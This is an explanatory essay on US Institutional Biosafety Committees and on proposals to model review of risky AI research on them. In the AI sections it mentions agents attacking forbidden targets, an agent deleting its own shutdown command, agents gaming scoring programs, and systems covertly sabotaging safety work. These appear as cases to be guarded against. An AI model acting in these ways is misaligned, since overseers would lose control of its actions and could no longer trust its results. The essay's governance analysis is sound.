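# Institutional Biosafety Committees as a model for local review of risky AI research

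## How Institutional Biosafety Committees work

An Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) reviews and approves experiments with recombinant DNA at a university, hospital, company or other research institution. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from separate pieces and that can replicate in a living cell. Many IBCs also review work with other biological hazards, such as infectious bacteria and toxins. In the United States, an institution must have an IBC if it takes money for recombinant DNA research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research. There are now thousands of IBCs, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025).

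Some authors have proposed that universities and AI companies set up committees like Institutional Biosafety Committees to review AI research that could cause serious harm. Whether this is a good idea depends partly on which experiments the biosafety committees review, who sits on them, and what backing they have when a researcher ignores them.

### Origins

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until the hazards were clearer. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the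 work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk of each experiment. NIH turned that principle into detailed rules, the NIH Guidelines, issued in 1976.

NIH is a funder and had no general power to license or inspect private laboratories, so it made compliance a condition of its grants. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 and 1978 to give rules on recombinant DNA the force of law, for industry as well as universities, but none passed. The 1976 arrangement is still in place. NIH writes the rules, and each institution that accepts its money applies them to its own staff through its IBC.

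### Reach and membership

The current Guidelines date from April 2024 and remain in force until NIH completes the broader replacement it put out for comment (*Request for Comment*, 2026). If an institution receives any NIH support for recombinant DNA research, all its research of that kind must follow the Guidelines, whoever funds it (NIH, 2024). A recombinant DNA laboratory funded entirely by foundations must therefore submit its protocols (written descriptions of planned experiments) if a colleague across campus holds an NIH grant for such work. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for recombinant DNA research there, or require the institution to get NIH approval for its projects in advance.

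A company that takes no such money does not have to follow the Guidelines, but NIH encourages it to do so voluntarily and relaxes one conflict-of-interest rule if it does. Ordinarily, IBC members may not review a project in which they have a direct financial interest. At a company that follows the Guidelines voluntarily, in-house members may review such a project as long as they do not work on it, presumably because employees tend to have a stake in everything their company does.

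An IBC needs at least five members who together know the technology well enough to judge its safety and identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two must be unaffiliated members, who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution; NIH suggests local health officials or people active in environmental concerns. An institution that does certain work with plants or animals must add an expert in containing them. Only institutions that work at either of the two highest biosafety levels, grow cultures of more than 10 litres, or study gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows) must appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and sits on the committee. NIH reviews each committee's membership. Since June 2025, it has also posted members' names online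 and expected institutions to publish their meeting minutes.

Institutions must report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses to NIH within 30 days. In a table comparing current and proposed rules, NIH (2026) lists overt exposures at biosafety level 2, and overt or potential exposures at levels 3 and 4, as requiring immediate reporting.

Two other forms of oversight often apply to the same laboratory. An Institutional Review Board (IRB) protects human research subjects, whereas an IBC focuses on containing biological hazards. Select agent registration is required by federal law for anyone who holds one of the listed dangerous pathogens or toxins, whether or not they receive NIH funding.

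### Risk groups and biosafety levels

An IBC uses two four-step scales, which are easy to confuse because their numbers often coincide. The first, the risk group, describes the organism. Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents, such as the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. Risk Group 3 agents, such as yellow fever virus, cause serious or lethal disease for which prevention or treatment may exist. Risk Group 4 agents, such as Ebola virus, cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no prevention or treatment.

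A biosafety level describes a laboratory's working practices, safety equipment and building. Level 1 is ordinary careful bench work and level 4 is the strictest containment. The risk group is only the starting point for choosing a level, because the danger also depends on what the researcher will do with the organism. Dengue virus belongs to Risk Group 2 and researchers may culture it at level 2, but NIH recommends stricter containment when they inject it into animals or study how it spreads. The level can also be lower than the risk group suggests. A researcher who moves DNA from a Risk Group 3 agent into a harmless bacterium may work at level 2.

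New constructs are harder to assess because an organism assembled from several sources may have no obvious parent from which to take a risk group. NIH advises starting with the highest risk group among the sources and assuming that every sequence will function as it did in its original host. The committee must also consider whether the combination could be more dangerous than any of its parts. NIH acknowledges that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process". The researcher makes the initial judgement, and the IBC makes its own. With a few exceptions, the IBC needs NIH's approval before it allows weaker containment than the Guidelines specify.

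### The six review categories

The Guidelines sort experiments into six categories, III-A to III-F, named after the sections that describe them. The category determines who must approve the work and when. Under the Guidelines, research begins when someone introduces the recombinant or synthetic molecules into organisms, cells or viruses.

| Category | Example | Who must approve | When |
|---|---|---|---|
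| III-A | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, where it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make a disease harder to control | The NIH Director and the IBC, after at least 15 days of public comment | Before the work begins |
| III-B | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC | Before the work begins |
| III-C | Giving an experimental gene therapy to patients in a trial | The IBC at the trial site, alongside any other regulators whose approval the trial needs | Before the trial begins |
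| III-D | Inserting a new gene into *Staphylococcus aureus* | The IBC | Before the work begins |
| III-E | Combining genes when every component comes from harmless bacteria or yeasts | The IBC | The researcher files the protocol on starting; review can follow |
| III-F | Handling DNA that is outside any cell or virus and has no modification to help it enter one | Nobody | No registration with the IBC |

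The toxins in III-B are those that kill half the animals that receive them at a dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Exact thresholds like this let researchers classify many experiments without asking anyone. III-A requires more judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a resistance trait "could compromise" the control of a disease. An IBC that is unsure can ask NIH for a ruling. If an experiment fits more than one description, III-A, III-B and III-C take precedence over the other sections, while III-F overrides III-D and III-E. The III-F exemption keeps large amounts of routine molecular biology off the committee's agenda.

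### One protocol from submission to amendment

The *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) of the Lundquist Institute in California for 10 March record an ordinary case. A laboratory wanted to put the gene for PD-L1, a protein that restrains immune attack, into human stem cells and grow them into clusters resembling the insulin-producing islets of the pancreas. It planned to deliver the gene with a lentiviral vector, a virus altered so that it can enter cells but cannot reproduce. It would copy the DNA in laboratory strains of the bacterium *E. coli* and put the modified human cells into mice.

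For a project like this, the researcher first files a document that gives the source and nature of the DNA, the host and vector, any protein the experiment is meant to produce, and the proposed containment. Arizona State University's *Policies and Procedures Manual* (2022) gives a typical timetable. Researchers submit protocols four weeks before a meeting. Staff screen them, the chair checks the proposed biosafety level, and the safety officer reviews the risk assessment. All members can read the file before they meet. The committee can then approve the protocol, approve it subject to minor changes, postpone the decision, or withhold approval.

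The Lundquist committee recorded Risk Groups 1 and 2 for its stem cell protocol. It placed the lentiviral work in category III-D and the *E. coli* work in III-E, and listed biosafety levels 1 and 2 for the laboratory and the animal version of level 2 for the mice. Then it voted 7–0 to require changes before approval. Several corrected clerical errors, such as a missing definition and wrongly ticked boxes. One had more to do with safety, because the researcher had written only that any procedures likely to create aerosols would take place under appropriate containment. The committee found this too vague and asked which procedures these were and how the laboratory would reduce the risk of exposure.

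None of the required changes concerned whether the experiment was worth doing. Under the Guidelines, an IBC assesses containment, facilities, procedures and training, and approves projects that conform to the rules. It does not have to weigh the value of the knowledge against the danger of having it.

Such votes seem to be normal, though a few meetings are a small sample. Baylor College of Medicine's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* (2026) for 21 April cover 15 new or renewed protocols, including studies of aggression in fruit flies and a first human trial of a gene therapy for a rare brain disorder. The committee approved 11 without changes and four subject to changes, and nobody voted against any of them. Twice, a member with a conflict of interest left the discussion and did not vote.

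Approval expires. At Arizona State University, approval for most recombinant work lasts three years, and the work must stop if the researcher lets it lapse. The chair can approve small changes, such as a new location, but new agents or procedures outside the original description need a fresh review. The Lundquist Institute's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 10 February include such an amendment to a different protocol, from a laboratory that studied *Staphylococcus aureus* and wanted to add a mixture of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The four members present voted unanimously to require changes first. They told the researcher to name every phage in the mixture, say which bacteria each could infect, discuss the hazards of the phages separately from those of the bacterium, and clean up spills with bleach instead of alcohol. The committee handled this and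 two other amendments in under an hour.

All of this relies on researchers bringing their experiments to the committee. At its March meeting, the Lundquist Institute committee also learned that the institute would report one of its investigators to the federal government for starting experiments without first getting the committee's required approval.

### The national tier

For more than four decades, the hardest cases went beyond local committees to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), a panel of outside experts at NIH that debated them in public. According to a 2012 NIH notice, for example, certain experiments that would make microbes resistant to drugs needed RAC review and then approval by the NIH Director. The RAC also examined trials of human gene transfer, the deliberate introduction of genetic material into patients. After a rule change in 2016, it reviewed individual trials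 mainly when an IBC or IRB asked it to.

In 2018 NIH proposed to end the RAC's review of these trials, drop the separate reports that researchers had to send to NIH, and remove the RAC's biosafety role from the Guidelines. In its final notice, which took effect in April 2019, NIH explained that other parts of the regulatory framework already captured much of the same information. Older accounts therefore include steps that no longer exist. Arizona State University's manual, revised three years after the notice took effect, still lists human trials among the work for which its IBC must go to NIH.

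Cases can still move upwards, but they now go to officials. A researcher who wants to do a III-A or III-B experiment petitions NIH with the IBC's agreement. The NIH Director decides III-A cases after public comment. For III-B cases, the Office of Science Policy sets the containment conditions after consulting experts it chooses for each case. If the Guidelines do not explicitly cover an experiment, the IBC may not authorise it until NIH has set the containment conditions.

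The RAC's successor is NExTRAC. Under the September 2025 charter on NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page, it advises the NIH Director, at NIH's request, on the scientific, safety, ethical and social issues that emerging biotechnologies raise. It has up to 25 voting members and meets about twice a year. The charter does not list reviewing individual experiments among the committee's duties, though it does not forbid this. The committee's four reports since 2020 all cover general subjects: how to identify technologies that need public discussion, gene drives, data science, and public involvement in clinical research. An IBC with a difficult protocol can still get a ruling from NIH staff, but no standing national committee is responsible for reviewing it in public.

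## The case for similar committees in AI

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) is the most detailed proposal to copy the IBC for AI research. Sara Jordan, then a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, wanted institutions to set up AI research review committees (AIRCs), with a federal committee above them to review the hardest cases.

The argument for such committees starts from uncertainty, as the biologists' argument did in 1974. An AI system might replicate undesirable traits or change related systems in unintended ways, and Jordan considers the risk about as uncertain as that of recombinant DNA work.

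This uncertainty is a reason to review experiments before they begin. Once a program has copied itself onto other people's machines, disciplining the researcher will not remove the copies. A committee that reads the plan first can ask for tighter containment while the plan is still easy to change, as the Lundquist committee did when it asked which procedures might create aerosols.

Biologists varied the scrutiny with the risk to address the concern that prior review would slow everyone down. Local committee members also know the laboratory and its people better than distant officials could. Jordan doubts that a single national commission could keep up with the number and range of AI projects. When a case is too hard for the local members, they can refer it to a higher body.

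### Earlier calls for review boards

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) proposed AI research review boards like those for medical research. AI experts would read each proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as software for sorting mail, or might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems of any kind. Yampolskiy and Fox considered AGI research unethical without careful safety design, because AGI systems could eventually outcompete humans for basic resources. A board could respond with supervision, funding limits, or a partial or complete ban.

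They cited two precedents. IRBs had managed to regulate experiments on people despite limited formal powers, and biologists had largely kept to the Asilomar rules even though breaking them might have given someone a competitive edge. Their own test for AI was cruder than either, since a board would decide only whether a project might contribute to AGI. General-purpose models are now everyday research tools, so a board using that test could end up restricting a large share of the field.

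Jordan complained that calls like this one, and law professor Ryan Calo's call for a Federal Robotics Commission, made a case for oversight without designing the board. They did not specify who would sit on it, what it would review or whether it could stop a project.

### Jordan's design

Jordan compared three local committees, the IRB, the animal care and use committee, and the IBC. She thought the IBC was the best model because it handles the research with the least settled science. She also liked its fixed risk categories. IRBs define risk more vaguely, and she cited research finding that this can lead them to make very different demands of researchers. AI researchers are spread unevenly across states and countries, so she wanted firmer definitions for them.

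Jordan still borrowed from the other two. She took the idea of a short statement of principles from IRBs, whose model was the Belmont Report of the 1970s, which based human-subjects review on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. She also wanted each institution to file an assurance, a written promise to follow the rules, and the government would have to approve it. The government learns from registration alone only that a committee exists. A public registry of projects, like the registries for clinical trials, would show where each project was taking place, how long it would last and who was paying. Jordan pointed out that drug companies register their trials and still protect proprietary information, in reply to the objection that companies might raise about trade secrets.

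She wanted people who build and maintain AI systems to have influence on an AIRC similar to what veterinarians gained over time on animal care committees. She also proposed a member to speak for AI as its capabilities increase, and thought AI systems might eventually review research themselves. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) later treated IRBs and animal care committees as partial models for overseeing research that could affect the welfare of AI systems, though an IBC has no such role.

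The committee would judge only the risk of harm to people, animals, the environment and national security infrastructure. Like an IBC, it would not judge the overall value of the research or critique the researchers' methods.

Jordan sorted AI systems into four risk groups, following the logic of the biological ones.

| AI risk group | Possible harm | Jordan's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to the decision-making capacity or welfare of humans or animals | Game software that predicts how players will perform and adjusts the game |
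| 2 | Limited interference with these, if nobody takes preventive or corrective steps in time | Autocorrect that weakens people's grammar; diagnostic software that leaves doctors less able to diagnose without it |
| 3 | Significant interference with human decision-making, welfare or self-concept, or with animal health; developers should build countermeasures alongside the system | AI that imprints emotionally, as in the film *AI* |
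| 4 | Irreparable interference, with countermeasures still a distant research goal | Superintelligent systems that could replicate beyond human control |

A parallel scale for autonomous systems runs from robot vacuum cleaners to fully autonomous humanoid robots, with two grades of self-driving car in between. Jordan then adapted the six NIH categories into graduated levels of review.

| Review required | AI risk groups | Example |
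|---|---|---|
| Local and federal committees both review | 3 and 4 | Deploying a system without corrigibility (the property of accepting correction or shutdown) or several redundant kill switches |
| Local committee reviews; federal committee advises, including on containment; an IRB or IBC may also review | 3 | Deploying a system that can replicate or correct itself in a loosely controlled, networked environment |
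| Local committee and an IRB or animal care committee approve; federal committee advises first | 2 and 3 | Piloting a self-correcting algorithm with monitored volunteers in a controlled setting |
| Local committee approves before the start | 2 | Testing a learning algorithm with no human or animal contact |
| Researcher notifies the local committee before the start | 1 | Reverse engineering an existing system when the outcome is uncertain |
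| Exempt | None specified | Teaching with an isolated system; buying a commercial AI system to study it |

An AIRC would have at least seven human members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one community member with no tie to the institution. This requirement for outside members is weaker than that for an IBC, which needs two. A named institutional official would take responsibility for the committee, and professional staff would keep minutes and track amendments.

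On the protocol form, applicants would describe the expected risks and benefits, the systems the project would produce, network access, cybersecurity measures, industry ties and publication plans. They would also include a dual-use declaration or an assurance about import and export rules. Dual-use research is legitimate work that others could use to cause harm. Jordan's examples include AI for surveilling or constraining people, tools that would enhance existing weapons, and wearable or implanted devices that alter soldiers' cognitive readiness. She preferred to send such projects to the federal committee.

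### A self-modifying agent on the open internet

Suppose a university group builds an agent from a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent can rewrite its own harness to get better at programming tasks. The researchers want to leave it running for a month with unrestricted internet access to see how much it improves.

Under Jordan's ladder, the researchers would clearly need permission. The project most closely matches her example of a self-correcting system in a loosely controlled, networked environment, which belongs to group 3. The local committee would review the plan and the federal committee would advise on containment. The researchers could not simply notify the committee and start, because the project is not a lesson on an isolated system and nobody could plausibly say that it poses no threat to human welfare. This does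 not seem overcautious, given an incident disclosed by OpenAI and mentioned in Honigsbaum's *Regulate or die!* (2026), in which a swarm of agents attacked computer targets that they had instructions to leave alone.

The risk group is harder to settle. Jordan's definitions focus on decision-making, self-concept and welfare, but the main danger here is that the agent breaks into computers, spends other people's money or copies itself. "Welfare" covers those harms only loosely. A committee member who thought the agent too weak to do much damage could argue for group 2, while one who thought it might spread to machines that nobody controls could argue for group 4. They would be disagreeing about the agent's abilities, which the experiment is partly meant to measure.

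Even if everyone agreed on group 3, the committee would still have to choose among the three levels of the ladder where it appears. If the agent has no reliable kill switch, both committees must do a full review. An agent that can rewrite its harness could delete a shutdown command stored there, but it would have a harder time with one that the host machine enforces. The committee would therefore have to find out where the switch is before it knew which level of review applied. Jordan also does not say what happens if the two committees disagree. At the top of her ladder both committees "review", while III-A, the NIH category she adapted, requires approval from both the NIH Director and the IBC.

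The researchers might also claim the other exemption. If their agent runs on a commercial model, they could say they bought an AI system and are studying its characteristics. The NIH Guidelines state which category prevails when an experiment fits more than one, but Jordan gives no such rule.

A committee could still improve the experiment without resolving all of this. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a real self-improving research agent that works under much tighter conditions. Its programs run in fresh, isolated containers with the network off by default. The agent cannot reach credentials or the code that grades it, each run has a spending cap, and a self-modification that produces a suspiciously large gain takes effect only after review. Even so, agents gamed lenient scoring programs four times, and two weaknesses in the hidden tests lasted a full iteration before the developers fixed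 them. An AIRC could ask the university group to start under similar conditions and to request network access later, in stages, as an amendment.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests starting with a simpler rule, that nobody may release a self-modifying agent without explicit, logged authorisation from a human. The rule would cover this project without any argument about risk groups, but it would not specify what conditions the person authorising the release should set.

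### The missing federal model

The university group needs a federal committee at either of the two top levels. Jordan based her federal tier on NExTRAC, which she describes as an additional check on risky projects, with hearings and decisions published in the *Federal Register*. This is a problem for her model because the duties listed in NExTRAC's charter do not include reviewing individual experiments.

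If NExTRAC does not review experiments, the body Jordan describes is the RAC, whose role had ended six months before she published. A federal AI committee that copied NExTRAC might write a useful report on self-modifying agents in general, but it would not rule on the university group's protocol. The local committee would have to decide alone, or ask agency staff, in the cases where Jordan thought local judgement was not enough. The same would be true for dual-use projects.

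Her design could still work with a different model. She says Congress would have to explicitly authorise the federal committee to review projects, and Congress could give it the RAC's old role. NIH ended the RAC's review of gene transfer trials because it considered much of that oversight redundant. The case for a RAC may be stronger in AI than it was in gene therapy by 2019, because it is not obvious who else would collect information about an experimental agent on the open internet.

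### The hazards Jordan concedes

Jordan expected researchers to find the adjustment uncomfortable, and she listed several ways in which review committees had already gone wrong. Rigid procedures can limit researchers' freedom and add time and expense to every grant. Well-meaning institutions can get into trouble with their regulators for a lapse in complying with a single rule. Attempts to work around these problems have led to politicised committees, stacked membership and capture by powerful interests.

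A committee can also be too weak. Without enough money, powers to investigate and enforce, and a fair way to appeal, it may frustrate researchers so much that some deliberately ignore it. If the agency above it is weak, nobody will back it up. But the powers that deter a defiant researcher also make the committee more burdensome for everyone else, and Jordan does not work out how to balance these risks.

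Jordan also leaves open who would be liable if an approved project caused harm. The researcher, the institutional official and the committee might each blame the others, and responsibility is even harder to assign if the system learned its harmful behaviour after approval. International projects add another difficulty because they may fall under several countries' rules. She suggests that standards bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers might help, but leaves the details to later research.

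### Boards inside AI companies

The nearest design for AI companies has a different origin. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) address internal deployment, which is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They worry that a company could use a powerful system to automate its AI research without noticing that the system was covertly pursuing its own goals, and that the system could then sabotage safety work or plant weaknesses in its successors. They also fear that a company could gain enormous economic or political power before outsiders knew what it had built.

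The proposal divides the work between two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test each highly advanced system before anyone in the company used it, apply the necessary restrictions, and write a report. An independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report and decide whether the company could use the system. If the board approved, it would write a policy specifying which staff and which other AI systems could have access, and for what purposes.

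The board's job would continue after approval. It could review usage daily, audit permissions, call in outside experts and use software to lock out users who break the policy. An IBC with the same powers could watch a laboratory's equipment in use every day, instead of depending largely on what researchers bring to it.

Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees for the board, because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. They suggest that government officials could sit on it instead as systems become more dangerous. They acknowledge that an external board's strength depends on its final authority, and that it may fail if others can dissolve or overrule it.

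They did not get this design from IBCs. The models they discuss most closely are the federal rules for select agents, new chemicals and new pesticides:

- To register to hold a select agent, a laboratory must submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies.
- A company that wants to test-market a new chemical must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the test poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum number of people who may receive the chemical. Stix and colleagues cite this limit as an inspiration for restricting access to AI systems inside a company.
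- A manufacturer needs an EPA permit to test an unregistered pesticide, and must supply the results of any appropriate earlier tests for toxicity.

All three sets of rules have the force of law, whereas the two AI bodies would exist only if the company created them. The proposal therefore borrows safeguards from regulated industries but, at least at first, leaves out the regulator. It also places review later than Jordan's does. An AIRC would review a plan before researchers began the experiment, while the Overseeing Board would make its decision once the company had trained a system and it was ready for internal use.

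### Recent comparisons with biology

The virologist Angela Rasmussen drew the contrast between the two fields more bluntly in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (October 2026), which retells recent incidents at AI companies as if the companies were virology laboratories. One laboratory's virus infects a competitor, and another of its viruses reaches Europe. The laboratory admits this only when its competitors are about to report it. A second laboratory boasts that it has made viruses too dangerous for most people to know about. After each episode, an imagined member of the public asks for an investigation, stricter regulation or outside oversight.

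Rasmussen argues that people would never accept from virologists what they accept from AI companies. She says that virology is regulated at the institutional, local, federal and sometimes international level, and that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. The institutional level presumably includes IBCs. But her post is satire, and it overstates the contrast a little. A private company that takes no NIH money can work with many viruses without having to follow the NIH Guidelines. The post gives a good reason to ask why AI companies face less outside scrutiny, but it does not show that a local committee would have prevented the incidents it parodies.

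A limited search found no proposal from 2025 or 2026 that names IBCs as a model for reviewing AI research. The closest is *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, which recommends tests before deployment, limits on capabilities and audit logs "comparable to those used in biosafety frameworks" for AI agents with access to certain scientific or cyber tools. But it recommends that IRBs, rather than IBCs, adopt its rule on self-modifying agents. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) also draws on IRBs, but proposes an international body that could require approval before high-risk AI research begins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that institutions using advanced AI systems for science require a documented safety case, independent evaluation and the ability to suspend a system immediately, but it doesn't tie these duties to any existing kind of committee.

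Other recent work connects biosafety and AI differently. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, for example, is about preventing accidents as AI increases the amount of biological research, not about reviewing AI experiments.

The case for an IBC-style committee in AI therefore relies heavily on Jordan's paper, which predates today's AI agents. Universities have tried other forms of review, such as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which researchers must complete to receive certain AI grants. But *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) surveyed theoretical proposals for AI boards, including one for an "AI Research Review Committee" that is apparently Jordan's, and found that none was based on observing such a board in practice.

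## The case against: the committees' record

Jordan took the IBC as her model, but critics say many IBCs have barely functioned. Their strongest evidence is that some committees approved experiments without meeting or existed only on a government register.

### Hammond's requests for minutes

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, wrote to 390 IBCs asking for their meeting minutes, which NIH required institutions to supply on request. According to *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), an investigation by the science magazine Undark, Hammond was looking for information about bioweapons research but found that many institutions would not share their minutes and that some did not seem to have active committees.

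Hammond (2007) described the worst cases to Congress in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*. Utah State University's committee held its first meeting, an emergency one, after he asked for its minutes. Its leaders gave members a list of projects the committee had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years. Emory University's committee met between 2001 and 2004, but it listened to staff presentations and did not review the biosafety of any project. AlphaVax, a company with about $42 million in NIH grants, recorded that its committee had met and reviewed an amendment in July 2006, even though the committee had not met for over three years.

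The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for a federal poultry laboratory where scientists had begun reviving the major genes of the 1918 influenza virus. Hammond asked for the minutes of the committee's review and learned that it had not reviewed the work. The committee does not appear to have met until March 2006.

Hammond was a campaigner, and he chose these examples to persuade Congress. NIH's biotechnology office and the committees replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines, according to a news article that GMWatch reposted as *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005). The office sent two memoranda clarifying what it expected. Misunderstanding could explain minutes with little detail, but it doesn't explain well why a committee never met.

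For a more systematic test, he asked every registered IBC in 2006 for three years of minutes. He picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or above and compared their minutes with public databases of federal grants. At two institutions, the minutes showed that the committee had reviewed every grant that seemed to need level 3 containment. At 11 they showed reviews of at least half of these grants, at 28 fewer than half, and at 27 none. The other 32 institutions had no such grants.

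Hammond concluded that full verification was impossible at 98% of the institutions. That figure is slightly unfair because it includes the 32 with nothing to verify, but even without them, full verification was possible at only two of 68, or 3%. A more serious problem is that only 27% of the institutions routinely named the organisms in their minutes, so some committees may have reviewed a project without leaving a record that Hammond could match to a grant. His test therefore shows that outsiders could rarely confirm that reviews had happened, but it does not show how many experiments went ahead without one.

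Active committees also made mistakes. In 2005 and 2006, researchers at the University of Wisconsin at Madison handled DNA copies of the entire Ebola virus genome at biosafety level 3, with their IBC's approval. According to Hammond, the NIH Guidelines required level 4. NIH was funding the research and did not notice.

### Surveys of the committees

An older survey, *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), was more favourable. GAO, Congress's audit agency, sent questionnaires to the chairs of all 312 registered committees, and 84% replied. GAO concluded that the committees generally complied with the Guidelines. But the chairs were describing their own committees, and even by their account only 41% of public-sector committees had adopted emergency plans, compared with 73% of company committees.

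GAO also warned against judging the committees by the field's excellent safety record. Many scientists thought recombinant DNA posed little risk compared with infectious diseases or hazardous chemicals, and much of the work was exempt from review. The same caution applies to the critics' evidence. A university with an inactive committee might have had no accidents because its experiments were mostly harmless.

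Researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010, and Undark summarises the results. Many of the committees that responded did not train their members, and many approved research through expedited reviews without input from the full committee. Both practices broke NIH's rules. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the IBC. Undark gives no response rates, but committees that answer questions about compliance probably comply better than those that don't.

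More recent work suggests that quality still varies a lot, partly for lack of money. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of biosafety professionals, found that many thought oversight was underfunded, particularly at smaller institutions. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) describes American practice as fragmented and highly dependent on each institution's resources and expertise.

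### Eight institutions in New York

In October 2021 Undark repeated Hammond's experiment on a small scale. It asked eight institutions in the New York City area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later, despite several reminders, none had supplied minutes. The Albert Einstein College of Medicine's committee had a public contact address that rejected messages from outsiders. Four institutions eventually sent minutes and invitations, and after nearly five months a fifth said its minutes were ready. NYU Langone Health held its meeting entirely online but made the reporter travel to a conference room to watch it.

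The meetings were more reassuring. Undark watched three and found brisk discussions of a wide range of research. Members at New York Medical College debated whether a study of adeno-associated viruses belonged at level 1 or level 2. At Columbia, an outside member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had adequate procedures to keep them from mixing. Rockefeller University's committee met only once in 2003, and the university ignored Hammond's renewed request in 2006, but it was among the four that sent minutes. The committees that let Undark watch may well have been the better ones, but secrecy about minutes does not prove that a committee is bad.

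### Judging colleagues' work

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thinks lax oversight is to be expected from this system because it gives the institution that will perform an experiment full responsibility for assessing it. He calls this an "inherent, built-in conflict of interest". A university gains grants and publications when a project goes ahead. Committee members who object cost their employer money and annoy a colleague, all to prevent an accident that probably would not have happened anyway.

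Zach Adelman felt some of this pressure at Virginia Tech, where he joined the IBC in 2007 as a young insect geneticist. Soon afterwards, NIH decided that the committee was not functioning properly and made it re-evaluate all relevant research on campus. Adelman later became chair while seeking tenure, which depends on the approval of senior colleagues. He sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work was not good enough, and some of these conversations became confrontational.

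Even so, Adelman came to believe that IBCs can work. He read protocols of 50 to 100 pages and assigned them to members with relevant expertise. When nobody at Virginia Tech knew the pathogen, he found a reviewer elsewhere. Researchers used to what he called "rubber-stamping" gradually adapted. He credits a committed chair and strong support from the university, though the improvements began only after NIH intervened. Ebright, who served on the Rutgers committee for 20 years, also says it functions well. The conflict of interest doesn't ruin every committee, but it makes a committee's performance depend a lot on who runs it.

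Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, replies that institutions have an incentive to be careful because a weak programme can get them into trouble. She told Undark that weak programmes are rare in her experience. The incentive is real, but it depends on somebody discovering the problems. Texas A&M University failed to report a laboratory infection with *Brucella* bacteria and several exposures to Q fever in 2006 and 2007. Hammond says it took a public records request and considerable pressure to uncover them. Failing to report them broke the select agent rules, so even rules with legal force need someone to check compliance.

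### A funder that does not audit

NIH pays for much of the research it oversees. David Clem, a city councillor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to this in 1976, when Harvard was planning a new laboratory. He doubted that an agency with an interest in promoting research could regulate it impartially or enforce the rules.

Jessica Tucker, then a senior official in NIH's Office of Science Policy, told Undark that oversight is part of NIH's mission to fund research responsibly. She said NIH staff step in when they find problems, but "we don't conduct audits, because that isn't really our role as a funder". NIH therefore relies heavily on institutions to report their own failures and on outsiders like Hammond to complain. It has little reason to look into a committee that never meets if the institution reports nothing.

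The main penalty is the loss of funding. Taking away all of a university's money for recombinant DNA research would punish many scientists who had done nothing wrong, so NIH is presumably reluctant to do it. The agency can take milder action, as it did with Virginia Tech, but only when it knows about a problem.

Ebright wants binding rules and an independent agency to enforce them. David Gillum, a former president of the biosafety professionals' association ABSA International, also doubts that NIH should police research it conducts itself. The proposal *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* acknowledges that Congress would have to pass legislation before such an agency could fully oversee research that receives no federal funding. Until then, the agency could only invite privately funded researchers to take part.

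### Companies, Cambridge and Boston

Many companies that are free to ignore the Guidelines have done so. In 1987 GAO found that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee, although the registered companies tended to follow the rules more closely than public institutions did. Two decades later, Hammond found that only five of the 20 largest independent American biotechnology companies had registered one. He counted registrations, so he would have missed any company that ran a good internal committee without telling NIH.

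Only two of the five companies gave him their minutes. Both were based in Cambridge, where a local ordinance requires compliance with the NIH Guidelines. Cambridge and Boston both require anyone who works with recombinant DNA to maintain an IBC, with or without NIH funding, and each city has its own independent biosafety committee. Boston's committee must approve research at biosafety levels 3 and 4. The city council also has 30 days to raise concerns about the highest-risk work, but it had never done so by the time of Undark's report.

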